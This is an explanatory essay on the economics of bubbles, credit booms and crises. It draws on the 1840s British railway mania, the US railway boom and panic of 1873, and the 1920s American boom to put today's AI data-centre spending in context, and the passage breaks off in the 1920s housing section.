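# Past investment booms, the 1920s and the AI build-out

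## What bubbles, credit booms and financial crises are

An investment boom is a run of years in which companies spend far more than usual on a new kind of long-lived asset, such as railway track, power stations or fibre-optic cable. The companies' share prices usually rise at the same time, and lenders often provide part of the money. Technology companies are now spending heavily on data centres, chips and power supply for artificial intelligence (AI). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has said that investors as a whole are overexcited about AI, according to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*.

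Earlier booms ended in very different ways. The collapse of America's electronics boom in the 1960s barely affected the wider economy, while the railway bust of the 1870s led, according to the magazine, to the longest slump in American history. Economists disagree about several of the concepts needed to explain the difference. The most familiar is the bubble, a rise in the price of an asset well beyond what its later earnings justify, usually followed by a sharp fall.

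### Crash, recession, financial crisis, depression

A crash is a large, fast fall in share prices. A recession is a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, according to the *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which keeps the official chronology of US recessions. A financial crisis is a breakdown of banks or credit markets. Depositors and lenders pull out their money, banks fail or stop lending, and even firms unconnected to the original losses cannot borrow. A depression is an unusually deep and long recession. It has no official threshold, though Equitable Growth (2022), a Washington research group, gives a 10% fall in GDP as one rule of thumb.

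The four can occur separately, though people run them together because the United States had all of them between 1929 and 1933. The Dow Jones index lost more than a fifth of its value on 19 October 1987, but the next American recession did not begin until 1990. The recession of 1960–61 came with only a modest fall in share prices and no trouble at the banks. In 2020 the pandemic caused a recession, which NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* dates from a peak in February to a trough in April. Share prices also crashed, but there was no banking crisis. Over a thousand American savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, failed between 1986 and 1995, while the stock market rose strongly.

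An earlier version of Robert Barro and José Ursúa's *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions* covers 30 countries up to 2006. It counts a real loss of 25% or more on shares as a crash and a 10% economic decline as a depression. It finds 232 crashes and 100 depressions, of which 71 matched in time, so most crashes (161) came without a depression, and 29 depressions came without a crash. War played a part in 41% of the matched cases. After a crash outside wartime, the chance of a minor depression was 22% and of a major one (a decline of at least 25%) 3%. The published version (Barro and Ursúa, 2017) puts the chances after a crash at 31% and 10%. Even the lower figures are well above the odds in an ordinary year.

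Baron's *Identifying Banking Crises* measures the severity of a crisis by the fall in bank shares. These fall before the shares of other companies in modern crises but fell after them in the 19th century, so banks need separate treatment. A plausible explanation is that banks in the railway age took losses that had started elsewhere, whereas recent crises have tended to start in lending itself.

### What borrowing adds

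A credit boom is a period in which lending grows much faster than usual relative to the economy. In *Leveraged Bubbles*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) studied share and house prices in 17 countries since 1870 and concluded that credit makes some bubbles dangerous. Bubbles that grew alongside a credit boom raised the risk of a financial crisis and were followed by deeper recessions and slower recoveries. The paper contrasts the American internet boom of the 1990s, which relied little on bank credit, with the American housing boom of the 2000s, which relied on it heavily.

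The mechanism is leverage, the use of borrowed money to buy assets. Suppose an investor buys 100 shares at $100 each with $2,000 of savings and an $8,000 margin loan, a loan secured on the shares. The lender requires the investor's own stake to be at least 20% of the shares' value. Then the price falls by 10%, and the investor has no spare cash.

| Step | Price | Shares held | Value | Loan | Investor's stake |
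|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $100 | 100 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 (20%) |
| Price falls 10% | $90 | 100 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 (11%) |
| Investor sells $4,000 of shares to repay debt | $90 | 56 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 (20%) |
| Price falls another 5% | $85.50 | 56 | $4,750 | $4,000 | $750 (16%) |
| Investor sells $1,000 more | $85.50 | 44 | $3,750 | $3,000 | $750 (20%) |

The 10% fall destroyed half of the investor's savings and forced the sale of 44 of the 100 shares. An investor who had paid cash would have lost 10% and not had to sell anything. If thousands of people have borrowed on similar terms, they all have to sell at once into a falling market, and their selling causes the next 5% drop and the next round of sales. Real lenders usually let the stake shrink somewhat before they demand money, which delays the first forced sale but doesn't change the mechanism.

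If the price had gone straight from $100 to $70, the shares would have covered only $7,000 of the $8,000 debt. If the investor couldn't pay the remaining $1,000, the lender would have lost it. If the lender is a bank, it still has to repay its depositors, so the fall in share prices becomes a banking problem. Quinn and Turner's *Boom and Bust*, a history of bubbles since 1720, cites estimates that banking crises since 1970 have cost between 15% and 25% of a year's GDP. The damage outlasts the panic because households and firms that took on too much debt cut their spending for years to pay it down.

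### The dispute over the word "bubble"

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) sets out the standard definition of a bubble. An asset's price is the sum of a fundamental part, which is the value today of the earnings people expect from it, and a bubble part, which buyers pay only because they expect to resell at a higher price. Nobody can observe the fundamental part, so a high share price may reflect a mania or reasonable hopes for growth that the analyst has left out.

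Eugene Fama, the Chicago economist most closely associated with the view that share prices already reflect available information, takes this further. For him, a bubble would have to be an irrational price rise that implies a predictable fall. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, Fama (2013) objected that research offers no reliable evidence that stock market falls are ever predictable (quoted in Alpha Architect's *Are Stock Market Bubbles Identifiable*). His objection rests on what he calls the joint hypothesis problem, which he explained in an interview with Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*. Any test of whether prices are wrong needs a model of the right price, so a failed test may mean that the model is wrong.

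Fama has said that he would be convinced if Robert Shiller, the Yale economist famous for warning of both the internet and housing bubbles, could predict the next ten. WABE's *What's A Bubble?* reported that Shiller joked he probably could, if he lived long enough. Large bubbles are so rare that no forecaster can build a long record of predicting them.

Historians mostly avoid the problem by leaving causes out of the definition. Quinn and Turner follow the economic historian Charles Kindleberger in defining a bubble as an "upward price movement over an extended range that then implodes". According to a CFA Institute review of their book, their cases had to show a doubling in price and a 50% collapse within less than three years. Jordà and colleagues use a similar statistical definition, counting a bubble when a price rises well above its long-run trend and later falls by more than 15% over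 three years. These definitions are workable, but because they include the fall, nobody can apply them with certainty until it has happened.

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) supports Fama's claim that a steep rise in an industry's share prices does not, on average, predict unusually low returns. But it also finds that a crash is substantially more likely after such a rise. An investor can therefore have good reason to call a market dangerous without having any reason to predict that it will fall.

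### Kindleberger and Minsky: credit that decays

Kindleberger laid out the best-known sequence of a financial crisis in *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), drawing on the American economist Hyman Minsky. It begins with a displacement, an outside event that creates opportunities for profit, such as a new technology or the end of a war. Banks and newer kinds of lender then expand credit to finance these opportunities. Rising prices make the assets better collateral, which supports more lending, and in the euphoria that follows people buy mainly to resell. Distress sets in when insiders start selling, interest rates rise or a prominent firm fails, and borrowers find that they cannot renew their loans. If everyone then rushes for cash at once, there is a panic. It stops when prices fall far enough to attract buyers, the authorities close the market, or a central bank lends freely.

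Minsky's own contribution concerns how the quality of debt declines during a boom. At the start, most borrowers can pay both interest and principal out of income. Later, more of them can pay only the interest and must keep renewing their loans. By the end, some can pay neither and depend on the asset's price continuing to rise, which Minsky called Ponzi finance. Years of calm encourage lenders to accept weaker borrowers, so the financial system becomes more fragile without any outside shock. None of the other accounts predicts this decline in loan quality, and an observer can check for it before prices fall by looking at the terms of new loans.

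Minsky's theory explains quiet periods less well. If calm leads to instability, bubbles should keep recurring, yet Despain (2021), in *Book Review*, points out that no major bubble occurred between 1931 and 1981. Minsky's explanation was that large government budgets, active central banks and the banking rules that followed the Depression restrained finance. This is reasonable, but it means that institutions explain much of what the theory had attributed to euphoria.

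### The bubble triangle

Quinn and Turner (2023), in *Bubbles in history*, argue that scholars have spent too much effort on whether investors are rational. They instead explain bubbles using the fire triangle of oxygen, fuel and heat. The oxygen is marketability, meaning how easily people can buy and sell the asset. A share in a company is easier to trade than a house, and a security backed by mortgages is easier to trade than the mortgages themselves. The fuel is money and credit. Low interest rates add to it by making borrowing cheap and by pushing savers out of safe assets in search of better returns. The heat is speculation, which means buying purely to resell at a profit. Speculation feeds itself because early gains attract newcomers.

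A bubble also needs a trigger. This can be a new technology, whose early users make abnormal profits and whose value nobody can yet estimate, or a government policy that pushes up prices, such as a drive to widen home ownership. The boom ends when credit tightens or the supply of new speculators runs out. People who bought because prices were rising then sell as prices fall.

A bubble needs all three sides of the triangle, so the triangle can explain the quiet period that Minsky's theory struggles with. For much of the half-century after 1931, governments in rich countries tightly controlled bank lending and the movement of capital across borders. Quinn and Turner also argue that the worst busts combine a political spark with heavily indebted banks, a claim about damage that the other accounts lack.

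The claim about banks seems better supported than the claim about sparks. The Economist traces Japan's property and share bubble of the 1980s to lenient taxes, low interest rates and financial deregulation. That bubble left decades of sluggish growth, while no long slump followed the internet bust, and both outcomes fit the claim about sparks. But the American railway boom had a mainly technological spark and ended in a very long slump. Despain doubts that anyone can settle what sparks a bubble, and thinks financial innovation is a better candidate than government policy for both the French bubble of 1720 and the crisis of 2008. Quinn and Turner concede that no neat set of measurements captures the triangle and that using it to forecast takes judgement, which makes it hard to prove wrong.

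### Perez: the crash as a turning point

Carlota Perez, an economist of technology, describes a longer cycle. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she identified five great surges since the 1770s, each lasting about half a century and following the same pattern. In the installation period, financiers lead by pouring money into the new technology, which leaves older industries short of capital. This period ends in a frenzy that builds far more infrastructure than current demand can pay for. A crash follows, then a turning point of recession and political argument, during which governments write new rules. In the deployment period, established producers take over from the financiers, and the technology spreads through the whole economy using cheap infrastructure that earlier investors paid for.

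In Perez's account, the largest gains come after the crash, and their size depends on the political settlement that follows it. Kindleberger's sequence ends at the panic. Some of the history supports Perez on infrastructure. Britain kept its railways after the mania of the 1840s, and video streaming now runs over fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid too early.

Her timing is less precise. She has only five cases, and the turning point can last many years. After 1929 the deployment period did not begin until the 1940s, with a world war in between. For the internet, she came to treat the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two halves of one episode. A scheme this flexible can fit most histories afterwards, so it is of limited use for dating a crash in advance.

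### Pástor and Veronesi: a boom and fall among rational investors

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi asked whether share prices could rise and fall as they do in a bubble even if no investor made a mistake. In their model, a new technology arrives and nobody knows how much it will raise or lower productivity. A few small firms try it, and everyone learns from their results. The rest of the economy adopts it only if the estimated productivity gain exceeds a threshold, which is higher when adoption is more costly, more uncertainty remains or investors are more averse to risk. With the model's baseline numbers, about 2% of new technologies are adopted across the economy.

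Early on, the technology's risk affects only the few firms that use it. Diversified investors can ignore that risk, so good news about productivity raises the firms' share prices. Uncertainty also raises them, because a spectacular success would add more to the price than a failure would take away. As economy-wide adoption approaches, the same uncertainty begins to affect everyone's income, and diversification no longer protects investors. They then want a higher return for bearing the risk, so they pay less today for the same expected earnings.

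Adoption can sharply reverse the effect of uncertainty on a new firm's price. Before adoption, the logarithm of the firm's price relative to its capital includes the term ½A²σ², where σ² is the remaining uncertainty about the productivity gain and A grows with the time horizon. Adoption changes that term to ½A²(1 − 2γ)σ², where γ measures risk aversion. With γ = 4, the value used in the paper, the multiplier on A²σ² falls from +0.5 to −3.5.

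On this account, nobody could have predicted the fall. Investors earn a fair return on average across all technologies, and the bubble shape appears only when a historian looks back at the few that succeeded. Unlike the other accounts, the model also predicts that older companies' shares should fall too, though less, and that the volatility of both groups should peak just as the technology becomes universal. Pástor and Veronesi found this pattern around the internet bust. Between 1997 and 2002, volatility tripled on the technology-heavy Nasdaq and doubled on the older American exchanges.

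Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran Pástor and Veronesi's model with the original code and found that share prices fall only in the simplified version, where the whole economy must decide whether to adopt the new technology on a single date fixed in advance. Close to that date, a little good news can change the decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, and the risk arrives all at once. When firms can adopt at any time, the risk builds gradually and share prices rise throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had reported that their conclusions also held in this version, but they had checked the ratio of price to capital, which falls there even while prices rise.

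The model also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving. But Gutierrez and Ready found that in the internet bust, both forecast and actual earnings of Nasdaq technology companies fell along with their share prices. That makes rational repricing of risk an unlikely explanation for the episode the model fitted best. The model's warning about hindsight still holds, because investors in the middle of a boom do not know whether the technology will spread, while the historians who later judge them do.

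## The railway booms in Britain in the 1840s and the United States to 1873

Britain in the 1840s and the United States after its Civil War both built railways faster than traffic could pay for them. British railways mostly sold shares, usually paid for in instalments, while American railways mostly sold bonds. If credit determines how much damage a boom leaves behind, as Jordà and colleagues concluded, the American bust should have been worse. It clearly was for lenders, but economists still disagree about its effect on the wider economy.

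### Britain authorises 8,000 miles in three years

The Liverpool and Manchester, Britain's first modern passenger railway, opened in 1830, and about sixty more lines followed within a decade. Most of them came from a burst of speculation in 1836 and 1837. That boom collapsed too, but the lines did well once they opened. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the boom as a wildly speculative mania that still made money for investors. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who studies technology bubbles, thinks the experience misled the investors of the 1840s, who had seen railway sceptics proved wrong once.

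Conditions in 1843 favoured a repeat, as the economy was recovering and interest rates were low. In 1844 the price of 3% consols, British government bonds with no repayment date, reached face value for the first time in over a century. Railways were also earning more. Gareth Campbell's *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012) reports that passenger receipts at the ten largest companies rose 41% between 1843 and 1846 and goods receipts 42%, while their track grew only 25%. Dividends at established railways averaged 4.4% of shareholders' paid-in capital at the start of 1843 and 7.3% by July 1847.

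A British railway needed an Act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Promoters lodged their plans by the end of November, and committees of MPs considered them the following year. Parliament received 63 applications in 1843, 199 in 1844 and 562 in 1845, according to *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012). MPs could not examine that many schemes closely, and some observers thought approval depended more on luck than on merit.

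The table's figures for the mileage Parliament authorised come from Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. Its figures for mileage in service and revenue come from Odlyzko (2012), *The Railway Mania*.

| Year | Miles authorised | Miles in service | Revenue per mile in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
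| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

The 8,000 miles authorised from 1844 to 1846 were more than three times the length of the network in service in 1845. Companies never built some of these lines, and the rest took years to build, so spending kept rising after approvals peaked. It reached about £44 million in 1847, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. Campbell (2010), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, cites estimates that railway investment was 5.7% of GDP in 1846, 6.7% in 1847 and 4.7% in 1848. Odlyzko notes that at the peak there were about twice as many railway labourers as soldiers in the British Army.

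Much of the building was defensive. Campbell and Turner argue in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* that established railways promoted new routes and merged with other companies to protect their positions. Each company had a reason to expand, even though expansion lowered returns across the industry.

Britain's railway bust lasted nearly five years, and only its first months resembled a crash. Campbell and Turner's index of all railway shares peaked at 1,984 on 8 August 1845 and fell to 1,623 by the end of November. By then the press had reported the potato blight, in September, the Bank of England had raised its lending rate from 2.5% to 3.5%, and promoters were rushing to file plans before the deadline. Prices of established railways held roughly steady through 1846, then began a long decline in January 1847. The index of all railway shares reached its low of 673 in April 1850,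 two-thirds below its peak.

### Shares bought on instalments

Subscribers to a new railway paid a deposit, typically about a tenth of the share's full price, and owed the rest whenever the company called for it. Suppose a £20 share required a £2 deposit. If buyers came to expect the fully paid share to be worth £22, the part-paid share would sell for about £4, so a 10% rise in the value of the fully paid share would double the subscriber's money. A 10% fall would wipe out the deposit, and the subscriber would still owe £18.

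Campbell shows how much of the excitement came from letting subscribers pay only part of the share price at the start. Subscribers who sold on the first day of trading made an average of 76% in 1844 and 107% in 1845. He estimates that they would have made about 5.5% and 7.1% if they had paid in full. By the end of 1845 the stock exchange listed 186 new railway companies with a combined full share value of £158 million, but investors had paid in £15.6 million, enough to complete about eighteen of the railways.

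The remaining money fell due mainly between 1846 and 1848. Shareholders who lacked the cash for a call had to sell those shares or other assets, much as a borrower with a margin loan must sell when prices fall. Campbell examined 971 calls and found that in the week of a call the share did 9.7% worse, on average, than railway shares in general. Over five weeks the gap narrowed to 4.7%, which suggests that about half of the initial gap came from a temporary shortage of cash among shareholders.

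Some shareholders stopped paying calls on their shares. Arrears recorded in 1848 show that default was more common when a share would be worth less than the call. Companies could sue these shareholders or take back their shares, but only after two months, and confirming a forfeiture took at least two more. A broker can sell a margin customer's shares much faster. These delays may be one reason railway share prices fell over years.

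### Railway calls and the crisis of 1847

Britain had a full financial crisis in 1847, two years after railway shares peaked. Dornbusch and Frenkel (1984), in *The Gold Standard and the Bank of England*, trace its immediate cause to the harvest failure of 1846 in Ireland and England. Britain had to import far more grain and paid for it partly in gold from the Bank of England's reserves. This was dangerous because, under the Bank Charter Act of 1844, the Bank could issue notes beyond a fixed £14 million only if it held gold to match them. In April 1847 the Bank raised its lending rate and abruptly restricted its lending, and even the strongest firms struggled to borrow.

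Merchants had agreed to buy grain at high prices for delivery in mid-1847, but by then the prospect of a good harvest had caused prices to collapse. More than fifty corn merchants failed in August and September, according to the New York Fed's history of the crisis, along with many of the firms that had financed them. In the "Week of Terror" of 17–23 October, the Royal Bank of Liverpool closed and three other banks followed. The Bank of England's reserve of notes had fallen from £8 million in January to less than £2 million. The following Monday, the government authorised the Bank to issue notes without gold backing. The Bank also charged a lending rate of 8%, then unprecedented, which drew gold back from abroad. Confidence returned, and by December interest rates had fallen well below their panic levels.

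The railways made this crisis worse in two ways. The economist John Stuart Mill argued that the crisis came from a shortage of lendable money, which had been reduced by food imports, continual calls on railway shareholders and the railways' own borrowing. Dornbusch and Frenkel add that many firms had speculated in railways, and doubts about these firms' solvency led depositors to withdraw money from banks. A parliamentary committee also counted the scale of railway investment among the causes. Without the harvest failure, though, the calls probably would not have caused a banking panic, because they had been draining shareholders' savings since 1846 and the banks had coped.

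### Could investors have known better?

Odlyzko argues that the British railway mania of the 1840s proves markets can be badly wrong, because ordinary arithmetic would have exposed the mistake. British railways had revenue of £6 million in 1845. Enthusiasts expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and many investors seem to have hoped for annual revenue of £3,000 per mile. At that rate, 20,000 miles would earn £60 million a year, which Odlyzko thinks investors implicitly expected by 1850 or 1852. That would have been more than 10% of GDP, and as much as the whole country paid in tax. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

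In the 1830s promoters forecast a railway's revenue by hiring "traffic takers", who counted the passengers and goods already moving by road and canal. Their forecasts for the lines of that decade were remarkably accurate. In the 1840s the method failed, partly because it did not allow for competition. Odlyzko thinks that anyone who had studied the method and its earlier record would have expected trouble.

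Promoters also underestimated costs and overestimated revenue. According to Odlyzko, they promised lines that would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, a return of 10% before running expenses. The lines actually cost 50% to 100% more and earned £1,000 to £1,500, a return of 2.5% to 5%. The York and North Midland Railway, in which Charlotte Brontë held shares, also earned little on its newer lines. An inquiry in 1849 found that its older lines yielded 7.0%, those authorised in 1845 yielded 0.6%, and those authorised in 1846 yielded less than 0.1%. Brontë wrote that her shares had cost £50 at issue, had once reached £120 and had fallen to £20.

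Campbell and Turner analysed the lists of railway subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Merchants supplied 30.7% of the capital, and gentlemen, nobles and military officers together supplied 34.3%. Women and clergymen supplied 1.2% and working-class subscribers about 0.1%, although popular histories often picture the buyers as widows, clergymen and other amateurs. The 3,248 people who appear in both years' lists provided almost half the money.

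The 1846 list includes only people who subscribed £2,000 or more, so it leaves out small savers just as the boom peaked. Subscribers could also sell their shares, and the lists do not include the buyers. The lists show convincingly that experienced businessmen funded the new companies, but they are weaker evidence of who held the shares when prices fell.

Campbell's work on prices tests more directly whether the market was irrational. For each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, he compared the dividend yields of established railways with those of 22 large companies in other industries, allowing for size and risk. (A low yield means investors pay a high price for each pound of dividends.) On current dividends alone, railways looked overpriced in 80 weeks. Once he allowed for dividend growth over the following two years, they were not overpriced in any week. When he extended the horizon to six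 years, they were overpriced in 41 weeks. Investors had correctly foreseen the next two years but missed the decline that followed, which Campbell calls "myopic rationality". An earlier draft, *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’* (2010), went further and denied that there was an economic bubble.

Campbell's test covers railways that were already paying dividends, not the new ones in which subscribers were placing their deposits. For the new railways, he could only compare share prices with the capital the companies needed, and on that measure investors valued them below the established lines. He also found that the timing does not fit Pástor and Veronesi's theory of rational repricing. Their model predicts that volatility peaks when prices bottom out, which in this case was 1850, but railway shares were most volatile in 1845 and 1848.

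Odlyzko and Campbell agree on much of what happened but disagree about what a careful investor could have known in 1845. Campbell says that the blight, the crisis of 1847 and the size of the eventual network were hard to predict. That is fair for the blight, but Parliament published the mileage it authorised. Share prices of established railways held steady in 1846 while MPs approved another 4,538 miles, so investors seem to have ignored public information. Odlyzko has the better case on this point. The subscribers' business experience doesn't weaken it much, since merchants and lawyers can share a bad forecast too.

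*The Times* asked in July 1845 where all the money for the new lines would come from, and *The Economist* had raised similar doubts in April. These critics worried mainly that construction would take capital from the rest of the economy. Hardly anyone asked how many passengers the lines would carry once they opened.

Many contemporaries later blamed the poor returns on fraud, especially that of George Hudson, the "Railway King", whose accounting tricks came to light in 1849. Odlyzko thinks fraud hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them. Share prices had been falling for more than three years before Hudson's exposure, and revenue per mile was falling at honest companies too, which supports his view.

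### American railways and the bond market

The United States doubled its railway network from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. These figures come from Liaquat Ahamed's *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026), a commentary that draws on his history of the 1873 panic to warn about AI. Construction spending averaged about 2.5% of GDP through the 1870s and 1880s. It peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP, somewhat below the British peak of 1847. The American stock market was still small, so bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the building. Governments also gave more help than in Britain, where private individuals provided nearly all the money.

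Bonds make a railway fragile because the interest does not fall when revenue does. Suppose a line costs $100 million to build and the company raises $75 million of that from bonds paying 7%. It owes $5.25 million a year in interest. If the line earns $8 million a year after running costs, the shareholders get the remaining $2.75 million, a return of 11% on their $25 million. If it earns $5 million, the company cannot cover its interest and faces bankruptcy. A railway financed entirely by shares and earning the same $5 million would pay a 5% dividend.

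American railways were struggling before the panic. Companies had built competing lines on the same routes, and much of the new track ran through thinly settled parts of Michigan, Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. By the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of about 350 railway companies were paying dividends.

Jay Cooke was the best-known banker in the United States. During the Civil War he had sold $2 billion of government bonds directly to the public. He then committed himself to raising $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a planned railway from Lake Superior to Puget Sound on the Pacific coast. Ahamed estimates that this would be more than $1 trillion today, relative to the size of the world economy.

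Cooke needed European buyers for his bonds, as Europeans had long financed American railways. But France and Prussia went to war in 1870, and European markets were in turmoil for the next two years. Political scandals had also damaged the railways' reputation. The Rothschilds, who ran the world's largest bank, would underwrite American railway bonds only with a US government guarantee, which Congress would never have approved. By early 1873 Cooke had raised just $14 million, and workers had laid less than a third of the track.

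Cooke would not abandon the project, so he began to lend it his own bank's money. His depositors could withdraw their savings at any time, but the railway could not repay him for years, if ever. Its few finished miles could hardly have earned the interest on its debts, so it depended on finding new lenders, much like the weakest borrowers in Minsky's account. On 18 September 1873 the big New York banks that had been lending to Cooke refused to lend him more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange then suspended trading for ten days.

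Frightened investors sold railway bonds of every kind. Within two years a third of all American railway bonds had stopped paying interest, and construction of new lines had almost ceased. Cooke's failure set off the panic, but it probably did not cause most of these losses. Fewer than a third of railway companies could pay a dividend, so many would have defaulted once lenders became cautious, whichever bank failed first.

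### The dispute over the slump

According to Brewminate, a history website, the NBER dates the slump that followed the US railway boom from October 1873 to March 1879. That is 65 months, compared with 43 for the contraction that began in 1929.

Later research suggests that the downturn after 1873 was shorter than previously thought. Joseph Davis (2005), in *An Improved Annual Chronology of U.S. Business Cycles since the 1790's*, redated American recessions using a single index of industrial production and changed more than 40% of the NBER's annual peaks and troughs before the First World War. On his measure, the downturn lasted two years. A blog post, *about that economic downturn of 1873* (2009), adds that Balke and Gordon's estimates of national output also show a two-year recession, while Christina Romer's show none. Edwin Frickey's older index of manufacturing falls by almost 10% between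 1873 and 1876. People at the time probably thought the depression lasted longer because prices fell for much of the decade, which shrank businesses' dollar sales even in years when they produced more.

Advisor Perspectives' *The Market Crash of 1873 and the Depression That Wasn’t* (2026) disputes that there was a depression. It puts peak unemployment at 8.25% in 1878, against 24.9% in the 1930s. It also reports that American shares lost about 13% after dividends and inflation, falling from an index level of 124.18 in August 1873 to 108.45.

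The share index is weak evidence here. Bonds had paid for most of the railways, so much of the loss fell on bondholders, whom the index leaves out. The unemployment figure is more useful, but it does not fully support either side. Unemployment peaked at 8.25%, far below Great Depression levels, but it was still high in 1878, which does not suggest a full recovery in two years.

The United States most plausibly had a sharp industrial recession of two or three years after 1873, followed by several more years of falling prices and scarce work. That is milder than *The Economist* suggests in calling it the longest slump in American history. A milder slump also makes 1873 a weaker counterexample to Quinn and Turner's claim about political sparks.

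### What the busts left behind

Campbell's index for established British railways, with dividends included, rose only from 1,000 at the start of 1843 to 1,067 at the end of 1850, while the index for other large companies reached 1,566. Anyone who bought established railways at the peak in August 1845 had lost about 44% by the end of 1850, even after dividends. Average dividends dropped to 2.9% of paid-in capital and barely recovered to their pre-mania level over the next two decades.

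A railway company can cut its dividend and keep running trains, but it defaults if it misses the interest on its bonds. If British railways had raised three-quarters of their capital from bonds at 5%, interest would have taken 3.75% of capital each year, and a business that could afford only a 2.9% dividend would have been close to default. This rough comparison ignores the money that British railways did borrow, but it suggests why similar overbuilding led to low dividends in Britain and mass defaults in the United States.

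Banks also played different roles in the two countries. In Britain the railways drained money from the credit system, but the panic that closed banks in October 1847 began with the grain trade. The Bank of England could stop it once the government relaxed the law. In the United States a leading bank had become the railway's lender, and there was no central bank to step in when other banks cut off its credit.

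Output suffered in both countries, though in Britain the railways' effect is hard to isolate. Paul Krugman's *Technology Bubbles* (2025) blames plunging capital spending for the recession that followed the mania. Railway investment fell by two percentage points of GDP between 1847 and 1848, a large drop for one industry. But the harvest failure, merchant bankruptcies and high interest rates of 1847 hit the economy at about the same time.

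British construction continued long after the enthusiasm had gone. Companies had spent so much on half-built lines that finishing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them, and investment in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845. Receipts at the ten largest railways grew by 44% between 1847 and 1850, but their mileage more than doubled. In Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble*, Odlyzko said that traffic kept growing through the "wailing and gnashing of teeth among investors".

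By 1905 railway revenue in Britain and Ireland had reached £109 million, well above the £60 million that investors had expected half a century earlier. The network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, within the range that enthusiasts had forecast for 1850. The network was wasteful, with many duplicate routes, but Odlyzko (2016) suspects that central planners in the 1840s would have designed a worse one, since few people then understood what the railways would be used for.

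Railway booms recurred in both countries. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) reports that a second British mania added about as much track as that of the 1840s, this time with opaque accounts and financial devices that Odlyzko compares to those of 2008. Ahamed estimates that the panic of 1873 set the US network back by about five years. Two smaller US booms followed, in 1881 and 1893, and both ended in busts.

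## The American boom of the 1920s

Each railway boom had built one kind of asset, but in the 1920s Americans spent heavily on factories, power stations, houses and cars all at once. People who bought shares in the new industries did much of the borrowing. In *The 1920s and the 1990s in Mutual Reflection* (2005), Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University who studies productivity, reports that share prices rose 17% a year from 1923 to 1929 while consumer prices hardly moved. He traces the boom to real technical progress that led companies to invest too much.

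### Factories, cars and profits

Inventors had developed electric power in the 1870s and 1880s, but factories took decades to gain much from it. At first one motor typically drove a whole group of machines. In the 1920s manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, which let them redesign their plants as single-storey buildings. They also bought cheaper power from central stations instead of generating their own. Electricity supplied just over half of the power used in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Factories were also adopting the assembly line, which Henry Ford had introduced in the previous decade. Manufacturing productivity grew 5.4% a year over the 1920s, about four times its rate in the previous thirty years.

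Car makers produced 1.9 million vehicles in 1919 and 5.6 million in 1929. Cars and lorries opened new land to houses, shops and warehouses, so the boom spread well beyond the car factories. Electricity generation more than doubled, which required new power stations and transmission lines. Radio was the newest of these industries, and its best-known company was the Radio Corporation of America (RCA).

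Gordon's figures for the whole economy are less impressive. Output per worker grew 1.8% a year in the 1920s, about the same as over the following six decades. Productivity growth slowed from 2.7% a year in the first half of the decade to 1.5% in the second, when share prices rose fastest.

Physical investment peaked early too. Spending on factories, offices, power stations and other non-residential building reached 7.1% of GDP in 1925 and fell to 5.5% by 1929. The 1925 share was a little higher than the share Britain spent on railways alone in 1847. Total investment plus consumers' purchases of durable goods such as cars fell from 27.1% of GDP to 24.8% over the same four years. Gordon thinks this decline was already weakening demand by 1929, and that strong consumer spending and growing stocks of unsold goods hid the weakness for a time.

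Profits rose strongly during the boom. *The Great Margin Call* (Borowiecki, Dzieliński and Tepper, 2022) reports that inflation-adjusted earnings per share at the S&P companies, a group of large firms, rose from $9 in 1922 to $20 in 1929. Measuring from 1922 makes the growth look stronger, because profits were still recovering from the slump of 1920–21. *Bubbles and Busts* (White, 2006) gives a longer series, with different dollar amounts because it uses another price base. In that series, real earnings per share averaged $13.50 in the 1910s and $7.60 in 1920–24, then reached $17.10 in 1929, about 27% above the 1910s average. Between 1925 and 1929, earnings per share rose 35% and share prices rose 138%.

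### Florida and the housing boom

The housing boom peaked more than three years before the stock market did. Builders started more homes in 1925 than in any other year before 1949. *Lessons from the Great American Real Estate Boom and Bust* (White, 2014) points out that Americans spent almost $10 billion on new homes in 1925 and 1926, about as much as companies raised from new securities in 1928 and 1929.

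Florida was the most notorious market, but it has no house price index, so the exact rise there is unknown. Prices in Manhattan rose 54% between late 1922 and the spring of 1926, then fell 28% in two years. In Washington, DC, which contemporaries did not consider a boom area, asking prices rose 38% after inflation. The usual national index shows a rise of only about 20%, but it relies on a 1934 survey of what owners had paid for their homes. The survey left out people who had bought at the top and since lost their homes, so the index probably understates the peak.

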